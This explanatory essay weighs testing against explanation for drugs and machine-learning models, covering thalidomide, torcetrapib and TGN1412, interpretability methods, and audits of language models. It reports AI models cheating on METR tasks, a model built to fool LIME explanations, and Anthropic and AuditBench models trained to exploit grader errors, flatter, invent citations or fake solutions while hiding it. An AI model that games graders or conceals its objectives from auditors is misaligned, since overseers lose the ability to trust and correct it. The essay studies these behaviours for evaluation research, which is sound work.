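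The longer figure is about 24 times the shorter one, and collecting more scores would not show which is right. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do the tasks without cheating should count cheating as failure, but the resulting figure of 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had already said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

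### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid these difficulties because, as with the theorem about knots, they can check a proof without trusting its source. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to give a large number can be very hard, but checking a proposed pair only requires multiplying them. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if the two factors were guessed at random.

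Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to whole theorems. An author, human or machine, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A model that cheats or makes things up can waste people's time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a fault. Users also don't have to assume anything about future cases, because a theorem about all whole numbers already covers every one they will use.

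In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those results by reading the arguments, and even a careful reader can miss a gap in a long one.

The formal proofs don't show that the remaining manuscripts are probably right, because arguments that are easy to formalise may also be the least likely to contain a mistake. Mathematicians could get better evidence by formalising a random sample of the rest. If 100 sampled manuscripts all proved correct, the error rate among the others would probably be below about 3%, by the rule of three. But nobody would know which ones were wrong, and mathematicians who build on a single result need that result to be true.

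Even with a formal proof, someone has to check that the theorem matches its author's claim. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because subtraction there has to return a natural number, and none are negative. A careless author could prove a statement that relies on this convention and present it as a theorem about ordinary subtraction. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

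Engineers can prove some facts about software in the same way. They might prove that a car's control program always applies the brakes when its sensors report an obstacle within 20 metres. But they cannot prove that the sensors will report every child who runs into the road, because nobody can specify in a formal language which patterns of light come from a child. For that part of the system, they have to go back to counting failures.

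## Whether an explanation protects against unknown side effects

Counting failures reveals only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to count. This is a common reason for wanting an explanation, since a doctor who knows how a drug works may foresee harms that no trial recorded. The argument runs as follows:

1. A test measures only the outcomes that researchers chose, in the people they studied and for as long as they watched.
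2. A treatment may also do harm that the researchers did not measure.
3. The mechanism that produces the benefit usually has other consequences as well.
4. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out some of these consequences and look for them.
5. Knowing the mechanism can therefore reveal harms that no test has measured.

Aspirin fits this well. Some of the prostaglandins whose formation it blocks protect the lining of the stomach, so anyone who knew this could predict that aspirin would make some people's stomachs bleed. (In practice doctors had noticed the bleeding long before Vane's finding explained it.)

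The argument is weakest at step 4. An explanation of how a drug helps usually describes one mechanism, but the drug may also act on the body in other ways. Pharmacologists call a side effect "on-target" if it comes from the drug's action on its intended target and "off-target" otherwise. Knowing how a drug helps can reveal only on-target side effects, and only if one also knows what else the target does in the body.

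### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, broadens the argument with an analogy to "technical debt", the problems that build up when programmers make quick fixes to old software. In 2012, for example, the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine update to its payment system, and for days millions of customers had trouble withdrawing money or making payments. Similarly, people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. Zittrain thinks this is often worth doing, and that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

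He dates aspirin's explanation to 1995 rather than to Vane's work in 1971. In 1995, researchers showed in atomic detail how aspirin disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. When such a debt ends therefore depends on how much detail a person wants.

One of Zittrain's three worries about learned models is that nobody can predict how they will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that any person would still see a cat, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with high confidence. They also painted a plastic turtle so that the classifier labeled it a rifle from every angle. Engineers have since reduced this weakness but not removed it. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and his colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist such changes, but it still mislabeled about a quarter of the altered ones.

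He also worries about what happens when many such systems affect one another. His example is a biology book that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

If each seller repriced once a day, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million after 41 days, and the cheaper copy did reach that price. But this example is poor evidence for the value of explanations, because each rule was a single line of arithmetic that its owner could understand completely. Prices rose that high because neither seller knew the other's rule, and a simple price ceiling would have prevented the rise.

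His remaining worry is that fewer researchers will look for explanations if money and prestige go to answers that have no theory behind them. Companies hold much of the data that learned models need, and they may be content with such answers. The harm to science is spread over thousands of decisions, so it gives a doctor almost no reason to refuse any particular drug, though it may give governments a reason to fund basic research.

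According to Zittrain, people with a theory also get advance warning when it stops working. A hospital that measures error rates can notice that its sepsis alarms are right less often, but a theory can give a warning sooner. Doctors know that lithium leaves the body through the kidneys, so they can lower a patient's dose when a test shows her kidneys failing, before she shows any sign of poisoning. A false theory can falsely reassure people, as when doctors in the 1980s saw extra heartbeats disappear and thought their patients were safer.

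Zittrain proposes a mild remedy that would let people keep using unexplained answers that work. He wants a public record of where people rely on such answers, and he suggests that companies deposit copies of widely used algorithms and data for academics to study.

### Twenty drugs and a million combinations

Drugs can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Zittrain argues that as unexplained drugs multiply, the number of tests needed to find such interactions grows exponentially. With 20 drugs, there are

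- 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs;
- 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 triples;
- 2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 combinations of two or more.

The last figure comes from counting every way to include or leave out each drug, then subtracting the 20 single drugs and the case of no drugs. A trial of 1,000 patients for each combination would need more than a billion people, and adding one more drug would double that number.

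Knowing how the body gets rid of drugs shortens the search. A small family of liver enzymes breaks down many medicines, and one of these enzymes, CYP3A4, breaks down a third or more of those in common use. Some drugs block CYP3A4, so other drugs that depend on it build up in the blood as if the patient had taken an overdose. If CYP3A4 breaks down six of the 20 drugs and two of the others block it, only 6 × 2 = 12 of the 190 pairs carry this particular risk.

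For example, the liver normally converts nearly all of the hay fever drug terfenadine into another substance before it can reach the heart. In 1990 American doctors described a woman who developed a dangerous heart rhythm after taking terfenadine with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug that blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme responsible for this conversion. The unconverted terfenadine had blocked the channels through which potassium leaves heart cells. Researchers then had reason to suspect every other drug that blocks the enzyme, and studies in volunteers confirmed the problem with the antibiotic erythromycin. The manufacturer withdrew terfenadine in the United States in 1998 and replaced it with the substance that the liver makes from it.

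None of this required knowing how terfenadine relieves hay fever. Zittrain's example of an unexplained drug is modafinil, which keeps people awake. Its American label lists the mechanism as unknown but also carries a warning that contraceptive pills may fail, because modafinil speeds up the enzymes that break them down. Doctors also know that some diuretics and painkillers slow the removal of lithium by the kidneys, though they do not know how lithium steadies mood.

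The figure of a million also exaggerates the problem. If every harmful combination contains a harmful pair, testing the 190 pairs is enough. Some harms need three drugs. Diuretics reduce the volume of blood. ACE inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure, and painkillers such as ibuprofen each weaken one of the kidneys' defences against this. In 2013 Francesco Lapi and his colleagues found that sudden kidney injury was about 31% more common when patients taking both a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor added such a painkiller, but they found no clear increase when patients taking only one of those two drugs added it. Doctors had predicted this from how the kidneys work, without searching through the 1,140 triples.

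Knowing which enzymes break down a drug can also make it seem safer than it is. Two enzymes break down cerivastatin, a drug for lowering cholesterol, so blocking one of them seemed fairly safe. Its maker withdrew it in 2001 after 31 Americans had died of muscle breakdown. Twelve of them had also been taking gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats. Researchers later found that the liver turns gemfibrozil into a substance that blocks one of these enzymes and keeps cerivastatin out of liver cells.

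### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, the best-known drug disaster, seems a strong case for demanding explanations. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) recounts how the German company Grünenthal made it while looking for an antibiotic. It had no effect on bacteria but put about 60% of patients to sleep, and in 1957 the company began selling it as a sleeping pill. Mice and rats had survived very high doses, so Grünenthal declared it completely safe, even for pregnant women with morning sickness. But one dose early in pregnancy could leave a child with shortened or missing limbs. By the time the company withdrew the drug in 1961, it may have harmed nearly 10,000 children, about half of whom survived childhood.

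Nobody knew what thalidomide attaches to until 2010, when Takumi Ito and colleagues identified cereblon in *Identification of a primary target of thalidomide teratogenicity*. Cereblon is part of a group of proteins that marks other proteins for destruction. They thought the drug caused birth defects by blocking this marking, but later researchers found that it redirects the marking to proteins that cells would normally keep.

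In 2018 two teams identified one of those proteins as SALL4, which helps limbs to grow. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (Donovan, An and colleagues, 2018) reports that SALL4 was the only protein destroyed by all three drugs tested on human embryonic stem cells, thalidomide and two related drugs. People who inherit one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have deformities so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have mistaken them for victims of the drug. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape say that other proteins may also contribute.

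Knowing how thalidomide makes people sleepy would probably not have prevented the birth defects it caused. In 2020 Masashi Yanagisawa and his colleagues reported that the drug still made mice sleep more when a mutation stopped it from binding to cereblon, a protein involved in those defects. The sedation and the defects seem to have different mechanisms, so someone could have fully explained the sedation in 1957, when the drug went on sale, without learning that it could damage limbs.

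Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape think the thalidomide case shows the importance of understanding what a drug does to molecules before selling it. But that understanding took more than half a century to reach, and a company could have discovered the harm much sooner by testing pregnant rabbits. In the United States, the regulator Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market with a simpler demand. After reading that the drug damaged some patients' nerves, she asked the company for evidence that it would not harm unborn children.

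Doctors could later use thalidomide safely because they knew that it caused birth defects, even though they didn't know how. American regulators approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy, 12 years before researchers discovered its link to the protein cereblon.

The explanation is more useful for new drugs. Companies are developing medicines that use parts of the thalidomide molecule to make cells destroy proteins that cause disease. They can now test in cultured human cells whether a candidate also destroys SALL4. For a drug that no pregnant woman has taken, this is better than waiting for births.

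### Torcetrapib

Unlike thalidomide, torcetrapib had a known target. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL particles. People with more HDL cholesterol and less LDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer expected torcetrapib to prevent them. The company tested the drug on 15,067 patients at high risk, all of whom also took a standard cholesterol drug.

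Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25%. But Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because patients taking the drug had 25% more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than patients not taking it, and were 58% more likely to die.

The drug's makers already knew that it also raised blood pressure. In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) asked whether this should have worried people more. They used stored blood from 472 of the patients to compare two ways of predicting the drug's effect after only three months. One was the Framingham score, which combines accepted risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure. The other was a score built from nine proteins, which researchers had picked from 1,130 because together they predicted heart disease well in other patients.

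| | Change in risk with torcetrapib, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Framingham score | Down 1.5 percentage points |
| Nine-protein score | Up 1.08 percentage points |
| Cardiovascular events in the whole trial | Up 1.2 percentage points |

The score based on accepted causes predicted an effect in the wrong direction, while the score based on statistical association came close to the actual effect. The result is striking, but it concerns one drug, and the researchers obtained it after the outcome was known. Several of them worked for the company that makes the protein test. The researchers also did not check how well the association-based score identified the individual patients who would be harmed.

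The cause of the deaths is still disputed. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. Aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, increased in patients on the drug, and the investigators suspected it too. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, attributes the deaths to off-target effects of this kind. Torcetrapib does have off-target effects, since it raises blood pressure even in rats, which lack CETP.

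*High-Density Lipoprotein* objects that the off-target effects would have had to be too large, because they would have had to cause the extra harm and also cancel the expected benefit. It puts that benefit at a 25% reduction in risk from the fall in LDL cholesterol and a 75% reduction from the rise in HDL cholesterol. The paper adds the percentages, but relative risks multiply, which strengthens its objection. The expected risk was 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 times the usual risk and the observed risk was 1.25 times, so the off-target effects would have had to make events between six and seven times as common.

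More likely, the expected benefit was mostly imaginary. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues tested another drug that blocks CETP and greatly improves cholesterol readings. After about two years, 12.9% of the patients taking it and 12.8% of those on a placebo had had a cardiovascular event. The theory behind torcetrapib therefore seems to have missed the drug's unintended effect and greatly overstated how much blocking CETP would help patients.

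Researchers are still trying to find out how torcetrapib caused harm. In the preprint *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) note that genetic studies of CETP alone had not reproduced any of the harms. They used inherited differences between people to estimate the health effects of each of 95 other proteins whose levels the drug had changed. Seventeen seemed to affect some outcome, and the changes in four of these were consistent with the rise in blood pressure. One of the four is puzzling because sildenafil, a drug that blocks it, lowers blood pressure.

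### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that activates T cells, a kind of immune cell, by attaching to a surface molecule called CD28. Its makers hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received it at about the same time. All six were in intensive care within 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, because their immune systems had released large amounts of inflammatory proteins called cytokines. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

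The makers had tested the antibody on macaques because the outer part of CD28 is identical in macaques and humans, and the antibody attaches to both equally strongly. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the monkeys had received 500 times the volunteers' dose. Researchers later found that one type of T cell, which can release large amounts of cytokines, carries CD28 in humans but not in macaques. This took six years to work out, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. The explanation may still be incomplete, as *Living in LALA land?* suggests that scientists underestimated the role of the end of the antibody that does not attach to CD28.

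Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that a British government expert group found no evidence of anything except an on-target effect. The antibody did what its makers designed it to do, only much too strongly. So the mechanism they already knew could have warned them, especially if they had used it to choose the dose. A standard formula gives the share of CD28 molecules that the antibody occupies:

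share occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + K)

K is the concentration at which the antibody occupies half of the CD28 molecules. The volunteers' dose gave a concentration of about ten times K, so the antibody would have occupied about 91% (10 ÷ 11) of their CD28. A dose 90 times smaller would have occupied 10%. The expert group recommended starting such trials at the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, rather than working down from a dose that animals tolerate.

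That recommendation makes good use of a partial explanation, but a simpler precaution requires none. If the researchers had given the antibody to one volunteer and waited a day, they would have spared the other five.

### What a partial explanation can reveal

With rofecoxib, a partial explanation did lead to a correct warning. The drug came out of research on aspirin. The enzyme that aspirin blocks has two main forms: one protects the stomach, and the other contributes to pain in inflamed tissue. Rofecoxib blocks only the second form, and patients taking it had fewer stomach bleeds than those taking older painkillers.

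But the second form also helps to make prostacyclin, which keeps blood vessels open and prevents clots. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues found that drugs of this kind make people produce less prostacyclin, and saw that this might endanger the heart. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after trials found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Researchers could not have learned from the mechanism how many more heart attacks and strokes there would be, or whether they would outweigh the stomach bleeds that the drug prevented.

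FitzGerald could warn of the harm because it came through the drug's known target and scientists knew something else that target does. Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure did not come through its known target, and cerivastatin's makers did not know enough about the second drug in the combination. In both cases, a partial explanation probably made people overconfident.

Knowing how drugs cause harm can be more useful than knowing how they help. After terfenadine and a few similar medicines caused deaths by blocking a potassium channel in heart cells, companies began routinely testing new drugs for this effect. They can run the test even when nobody knows how a drug works. But such tests detect only harms that arise in a way already known from an earlier drug, so thalidomide would have passed every test of this kind that existed in 1957.

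### Applying results to different people

Explanations may also help when doctors apply a trial's results to patients unlike those in the trial, or when safety tests were done on animals. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice showed no typical thalidomide defects at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while humans are sensitive to 0.5, a dose 8,000 times smaller.

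To apply the results of a drug test in mice to people, a researcher needs to know that mice and people are alike in the ways that matter. The philosopher Daniel Steel noticed that this looks circular, and he calls the problem the extrapolator's circle. The researcher can hardly know which similarities matter, or whether they exist, unless she already knows what the drug does in people, in which case she would not need the mice.

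Williamson answers that a researcher can compare the mechanisms without first measuring the outcome in people. Steel himself suggests tracing the mechanism in the animal and then comparing only the stages where humans are most likely to differ, such as whether the same enzymes process a chemical and whether the product damages DNA. Sometimes researchers need even less detail. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes economists who applied laboratory results to real auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They left much of the mechanism unexplained but had good reasons to think it worked the same way in the laboratory and in the auctions.

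IARC, the cancer agency, reasons this way about chemicals that nobody can ethically test on people. It had no human studies that measured exposure to benzo[a]pyrene, a substance in soot and tobacco smoke. It still classed the substance as a cause of human cancer, because it knew in detail how the substance causes cancer in animals and had excellent evidence that the same steps occur in humans. D-limonene, which comes from citrus peel, gives male rats kidney tumours, but IARC did not class it as a cause of human cancer because the tumours depend on a protein that only male rats have.

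These examples show that there is no vicious circle, but the comparison is harder than the answer suggests. TGN1412's makers compared the structure of CD28 and how strongly the drug attaches to it, and found both the same. The difference was in which cells carry CD28, which they did not know to check. Researchers who gave mice a human version of cereblon expected thalidomide to cause limb defects, but it caused none, because mouse SALL4 also differs from the human version.

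It is also easier to show that a chemical's danger carries over from rats to people than to show that it doesn't, because researchers need to find only one harmful route that exists in both, with nothing in people that cancels it, whereas to conclude that the chemical is harmless to people they must rule out every harmful route. For example, by 1982 researchers had established that DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, causes cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the danger to humans because the tumours in rats and mice seemed to arise in a way that did not apply to people. By 2011 researchers had found further routes, some of which do apply to people, and IARC raised the rating again.

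Doctors can sometimes protect a new group of patients without comparing mechanisms. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, occasionally causes a reaction in which the skin blisters and peels off, and this is much more common in some Asian populations than in Europeans. In 2004 researchers in Taiwan studied 44 patients who had had the reaction and found that all of them carried the same variant of an immune gene, compared with about 3% of those who tolerated the drug. Doctors in Taiwan later tested 4,877 people before treatment and gave other medicines to those with the variant. At past rates, about ten of the 4,877 would have had the reaction, but none did. The doctors relied on the correlation between the variant and the reaction, and did not have to know how the drug and the gene together damage the skin.

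### Whether to wait

Suppose a new treatment saves ten lives a year for every 1,000 patients, but there is a 5% chance that it also has a side effect that kills 100 of those 1,000 each year. The patients are so ill that doctors would blame the disease for these deaths. One year of research would settle whether the side effect exists. A health service planning for the next 11 years can treat patients and never investigate, wait for the research before treating anyone, or treat patients while the research goes on.

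If it never investigates, the expected number of lives saved per 1,000 patients is

11 × (10 − 0.05 × 100) = 55

If it waits, it saves nobody in the first year. It then has a 95% chance of learning that the treatment is safe and using it for ten years, which gives

0.95 × 10 × 10 = 95

If it treats patients during the research, it gains another 10 − 5 = 5 lives in the first year, for a total of 100. The table repeats the calculation for a 15% chance of harm.

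| Choice | 5% chance of harm | 15% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Treat and never investigate | 55 | −55 |
| Wait for the research | 95 | 85 |
| Treat while investigating | 100 | 80 |

Treating and waiting differ only in the first year, when treatment saves 10 lives and the expected loss from the harm is 100 lives multiplied by its probability. The health service should therefore treat patients in the meantime if the chance of harm is below 10%, and wait if it is above 10%. Not investigating is the worst choice in both columns. At a 5% chance of harm, the research is expected to save 45 lives, even though it will probably find nothing.

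The research would still be worthwhile if it missed a real harm one time in five. At a 5% chance of harm, treating while investigating would then save 91 lives and waiting would save 86, both far more than 55. A larger trial would do just as well as research into the mechanism if it could find the harm within the year.

The calculation assumes that the health service can stop the treatment once it learns of the harm. Suppose that it cannot, perhaps because the treatment is a permanent implant or a change to the water supply. Treating while investigating is then no better than never investigating, because nobody can act on the answer. At a 5% chance of harm it saves 55 lives and waiting saves 95. More generally, if p is the chance of harm, waiting is better whenever

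100 × (1 − p) > 11 × (10 − 100p)

which simplifies to p > 1%. Being unable to reverse the decision lowers the acceptable risk from 10% to 1%, although the treatment and the harm are the same.

Zittrain aptly compares machine learning with asbestos, which builders put into walls where people forgot about it and where it was expensive to remove. A hospital that keeps its old way of detecting sepsis, and staff who remember how to use it, can switch off a faulty model in an afternoon. If the hospital has dismissed those staff and connected the model to ten other systems, removing the model is much harder, so the hospital should have sought better evidence before adopting it.

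Late harms are a different problem, because watching patients for a year can't reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear. *Beyond Body Weight* notes that short-term studies of rofecoxib were reassuring and that only long trials exposed the danger. People therefore need a sign that appears before the harm. Knowledge of a mechanism can provide one, as FitzGerald's measurements of prostacyclin did. An unexplained measurement like the nine-protein score might also provide one if it proved accurate for other drugs.

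Diethylstilbestrol, an artificial hormone, did harm that took a generation to appear. Doctors gave it to several million pregnant women from the 1940s onwards to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues described eight young women with a rare cancer of the vagina. The mothers of seven had taken the hormone during pregnancy. No trial of ordinary length could have discovered this harm. But in 1953 William Dieckmann and his colleagues had reported that the hormone did not prevent miscarriages, after a trial of more than 1,600 women. Doctors who acted on that result would have stopped prescribing it 18 years before anyone knew about the cancers.

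## Whether explaining a model finds faults that testing misses

Doctors can look for a drug's unknown harms by studying its mechanism as well as patients' records. Similarly, a hospital can examine how a sepsis model produces its warnings, and many people hope this would reveal faults that testing has missed. How well this works depends on the kind of explanation the hospital can get.

### Three ways to explain a model

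When a model is simple enough to read, an expert can spot a faulty rule, such as the one that made asthma seem to protect pneumonia patients. But she may overlook a fault in the choice of what to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues reported on a program that helped choose which American patients should get extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, so the program selected too few of them. Every weight in such a program could be correct for predicting costs, and an expert reading it would see nothing wrong unless she asked whether cost is a good measure of illness. The researchers found the fault by comparing the program's scores with records of how ill the patients were.

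If a model is too complex to read, researchers can approximate it afterwards with something simpler, called a post hoc explanation. One such method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a weighted sum to the results. Other methods colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. A fault might then appear as a large weight on a patient's race, or as a bright patch over a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. People will miss the fault if the approximation differs from the model where the model is faulty. An approximation that gives the same answer as the model for 97% of patients could give a different answer for every patient with a condition that 3% of them have.

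Someone can also design a model to produce misleading LIME explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues made a program that based its decisions about real people on their race. The altered copies that LIME produces seldom look like real people, so the program could detect most of them and use a harmless feature to make those decisions. LIME's explanations then mostly left out race. Volkswagen's cars similarly detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions during them.

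Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct a model's computation. The model processes an input by calculating long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these down into features, many of which people can label, such as "French text" or "computer code". A fault might appear as a feature for "this is a test" that becomes active and changes the answer. Researchers could miss it if the autoencoder fails to capture the feature, if they label it wrongly, or if the model spreads the same computation over thousands of features that each have little effect.

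A reconstruction of a language model's computation can contradict the model's own account of it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

### The dispute over approximations

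Cynthia Rudin set out the case for readable models in 2019. If an approximation always agreed with the opaque model, people could use the approximation and discard the model. If it sometimes disagrees, it sometimes gives a false account of the model, and users cannot tell when. She concludes that people making grave decisions should use a readable model from the start. She also denies that this usually costs accuracy, at least for data that fit in a table. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It says yes for

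- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

These rules do about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they treat young men and young women differently, and can object.

But people who can see a fault don't always notice it. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues asked volunteers to use a model to estimate the prices of New York flats. The model badly overpriced some odd flats, such as one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom. Volunteers who could see the model's weights corrected these mistakes less well than those who couldn't, apparently because they had too much to look at. Readable models are also harder to build for images, where a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

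In 2021, Boris Babic and his colleagues argued that post hoc explanations in medicine give doctors only the appearance of understanding, because they come from an approximation of the model that need not reach its outputs in the same way. Two patients who are nearly alike may also get quite different explanations. Unlike Rudin, they think regulators should focus less on explanations and more on whether a program is safe and effective, requiring clinical trials if necessary.

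*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) discusses further objections, some of them mathematical. For most models of any complexity, finding an explanation that is both simple and faithful would take an impractical amount of computing, and some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will behave. Oh replies that scientists often learn from simplified accounts that are partly false, and that an explanation can be useful if it suggests a hypothesis about the world that somebody then tests.

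Oh's defence of how the retina researchers worked is fair. They tested the ideas they got from the maps on new images, so even a map that misdescribed the network could have led them to a real difference. But the defence does not much help someone looking for faults in a hospital's model, because she needs an accurate account of that model.

Huang and Grote (2026) conclude in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that explanations such as "you would have got the loan if you earned $5,000 more" are a poor way to detect errors in the data. Suppose a bank has recorded a woman's income as $30,000 when it is really $50,000. Its model would have approved the loan if she had earned $40,000 or had held one credit card fewer. The explanation mentions only the smaller change, so she cancels a card and never learns about the error.

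Huang and Grote suggest letting people test the model on a limited number of cases they choose themselves. The woman could test it with an income of $50,000. When the model approved the loan, she would know that the bank had the wrong figure for her income.

The philosopher David Watson complained in 2022 that people who design explanation methods pay little attention to error rates and severe testing. A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Showing that a heat map lights up the dog in a photograph of a dog is not a severe test, because a program that just picked out the most prominent object would pass it too. Julius Adebayo and others ran a more severe test in 2018. They replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones and made the maps again. Some methods produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps could hardly have shown what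 the network had learned.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Explanations have exposed real faults. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee studied networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. As in Vandenburgh's example, images of patients with and without the disease came from different collections. The networks ranked new images from the same collections almost perfectly but did much worse on images from elsewhere. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped these letters between images, the networks' scores changed.

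External validation had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped to identify the fault. DeGrave and his colleagues add that external validation can miss a shortcut if the other hospital marks its X-rays the same way. They therefore regard explanations as a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

Those researchers knew that the collections differed and had good reason to expect a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when nobody suspects one. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, used to estimate the age of a child's bones, every image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the shortcut to other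 images made it give the answer linked to it more than 85% of the time. For a sound network the figure was below 10%.

When the tag was in the image, the heat maps usually highlighted it. They also highlighted it somewhat for sound networks that ignored it, so a map could wrongly suggest a fault. None of the methods worked well for the blur, which has no clear shape to highlight. When the tag was not in the image, the maps could not show it. The maps of faulty and sound networks still looked different in such images, but someone with only one network couldn't see the difference or know what it meant.

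The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers for the faulty network.

| What people saw besides the predictions | Without a warning | With a warning |
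|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The training images that most affected the output | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as "stripes" | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty network. Explanations did make the others less enthusiastic about it, but the training images also lowered the rating of a sound network from 4 to 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown shortcut after all. That measure compares explanations of faulty models with explanations of sound ones, which a hospital with a single model cannot do.

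### Hidden objectives in language models

Faults in language models can be harder to find because a model may hide them when asked. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model aimed for high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their known errors, and would not admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

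| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's internal numbers and its training data | All three found the objective |
| One | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The contest therefore shows that fuller access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from explaining the model and how much from reading its training data. With only four teams, the losing team's failure might also be partly due to chance.

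Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, because a person who has played it once knows the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' results found it 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's activations and a search of its training data were both key to finding the objective.

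A larger study was less favourable to such tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They gave an AI investigator one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it did so in 58%. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, and required no access to the investigated model's internal workings.

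How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In the easier group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference in models that had learned from example conversations, and they made the investigator slightly worse in models with stronger training against confessing.

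In one of the models biased against laws regulating AI, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs by conversation alone. It found the bias in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features about regulation and criticism of governments, and in 15 with the tool that generated varied openings. Another model faked its solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder showed features about programming contests, but the investigator did not form the right hypothesis from this clue. It asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault.

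Better tools may change these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved method of steering, which adds numbers to a model's activations to push it towards honest answers. An investigator using it found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The best conversational tool in *AuditBench* did about as well, finding 83% to 87% on the same kinds of model. Steering can reveal a fault without explaining it, because the steered model's answers may simply disclose it.

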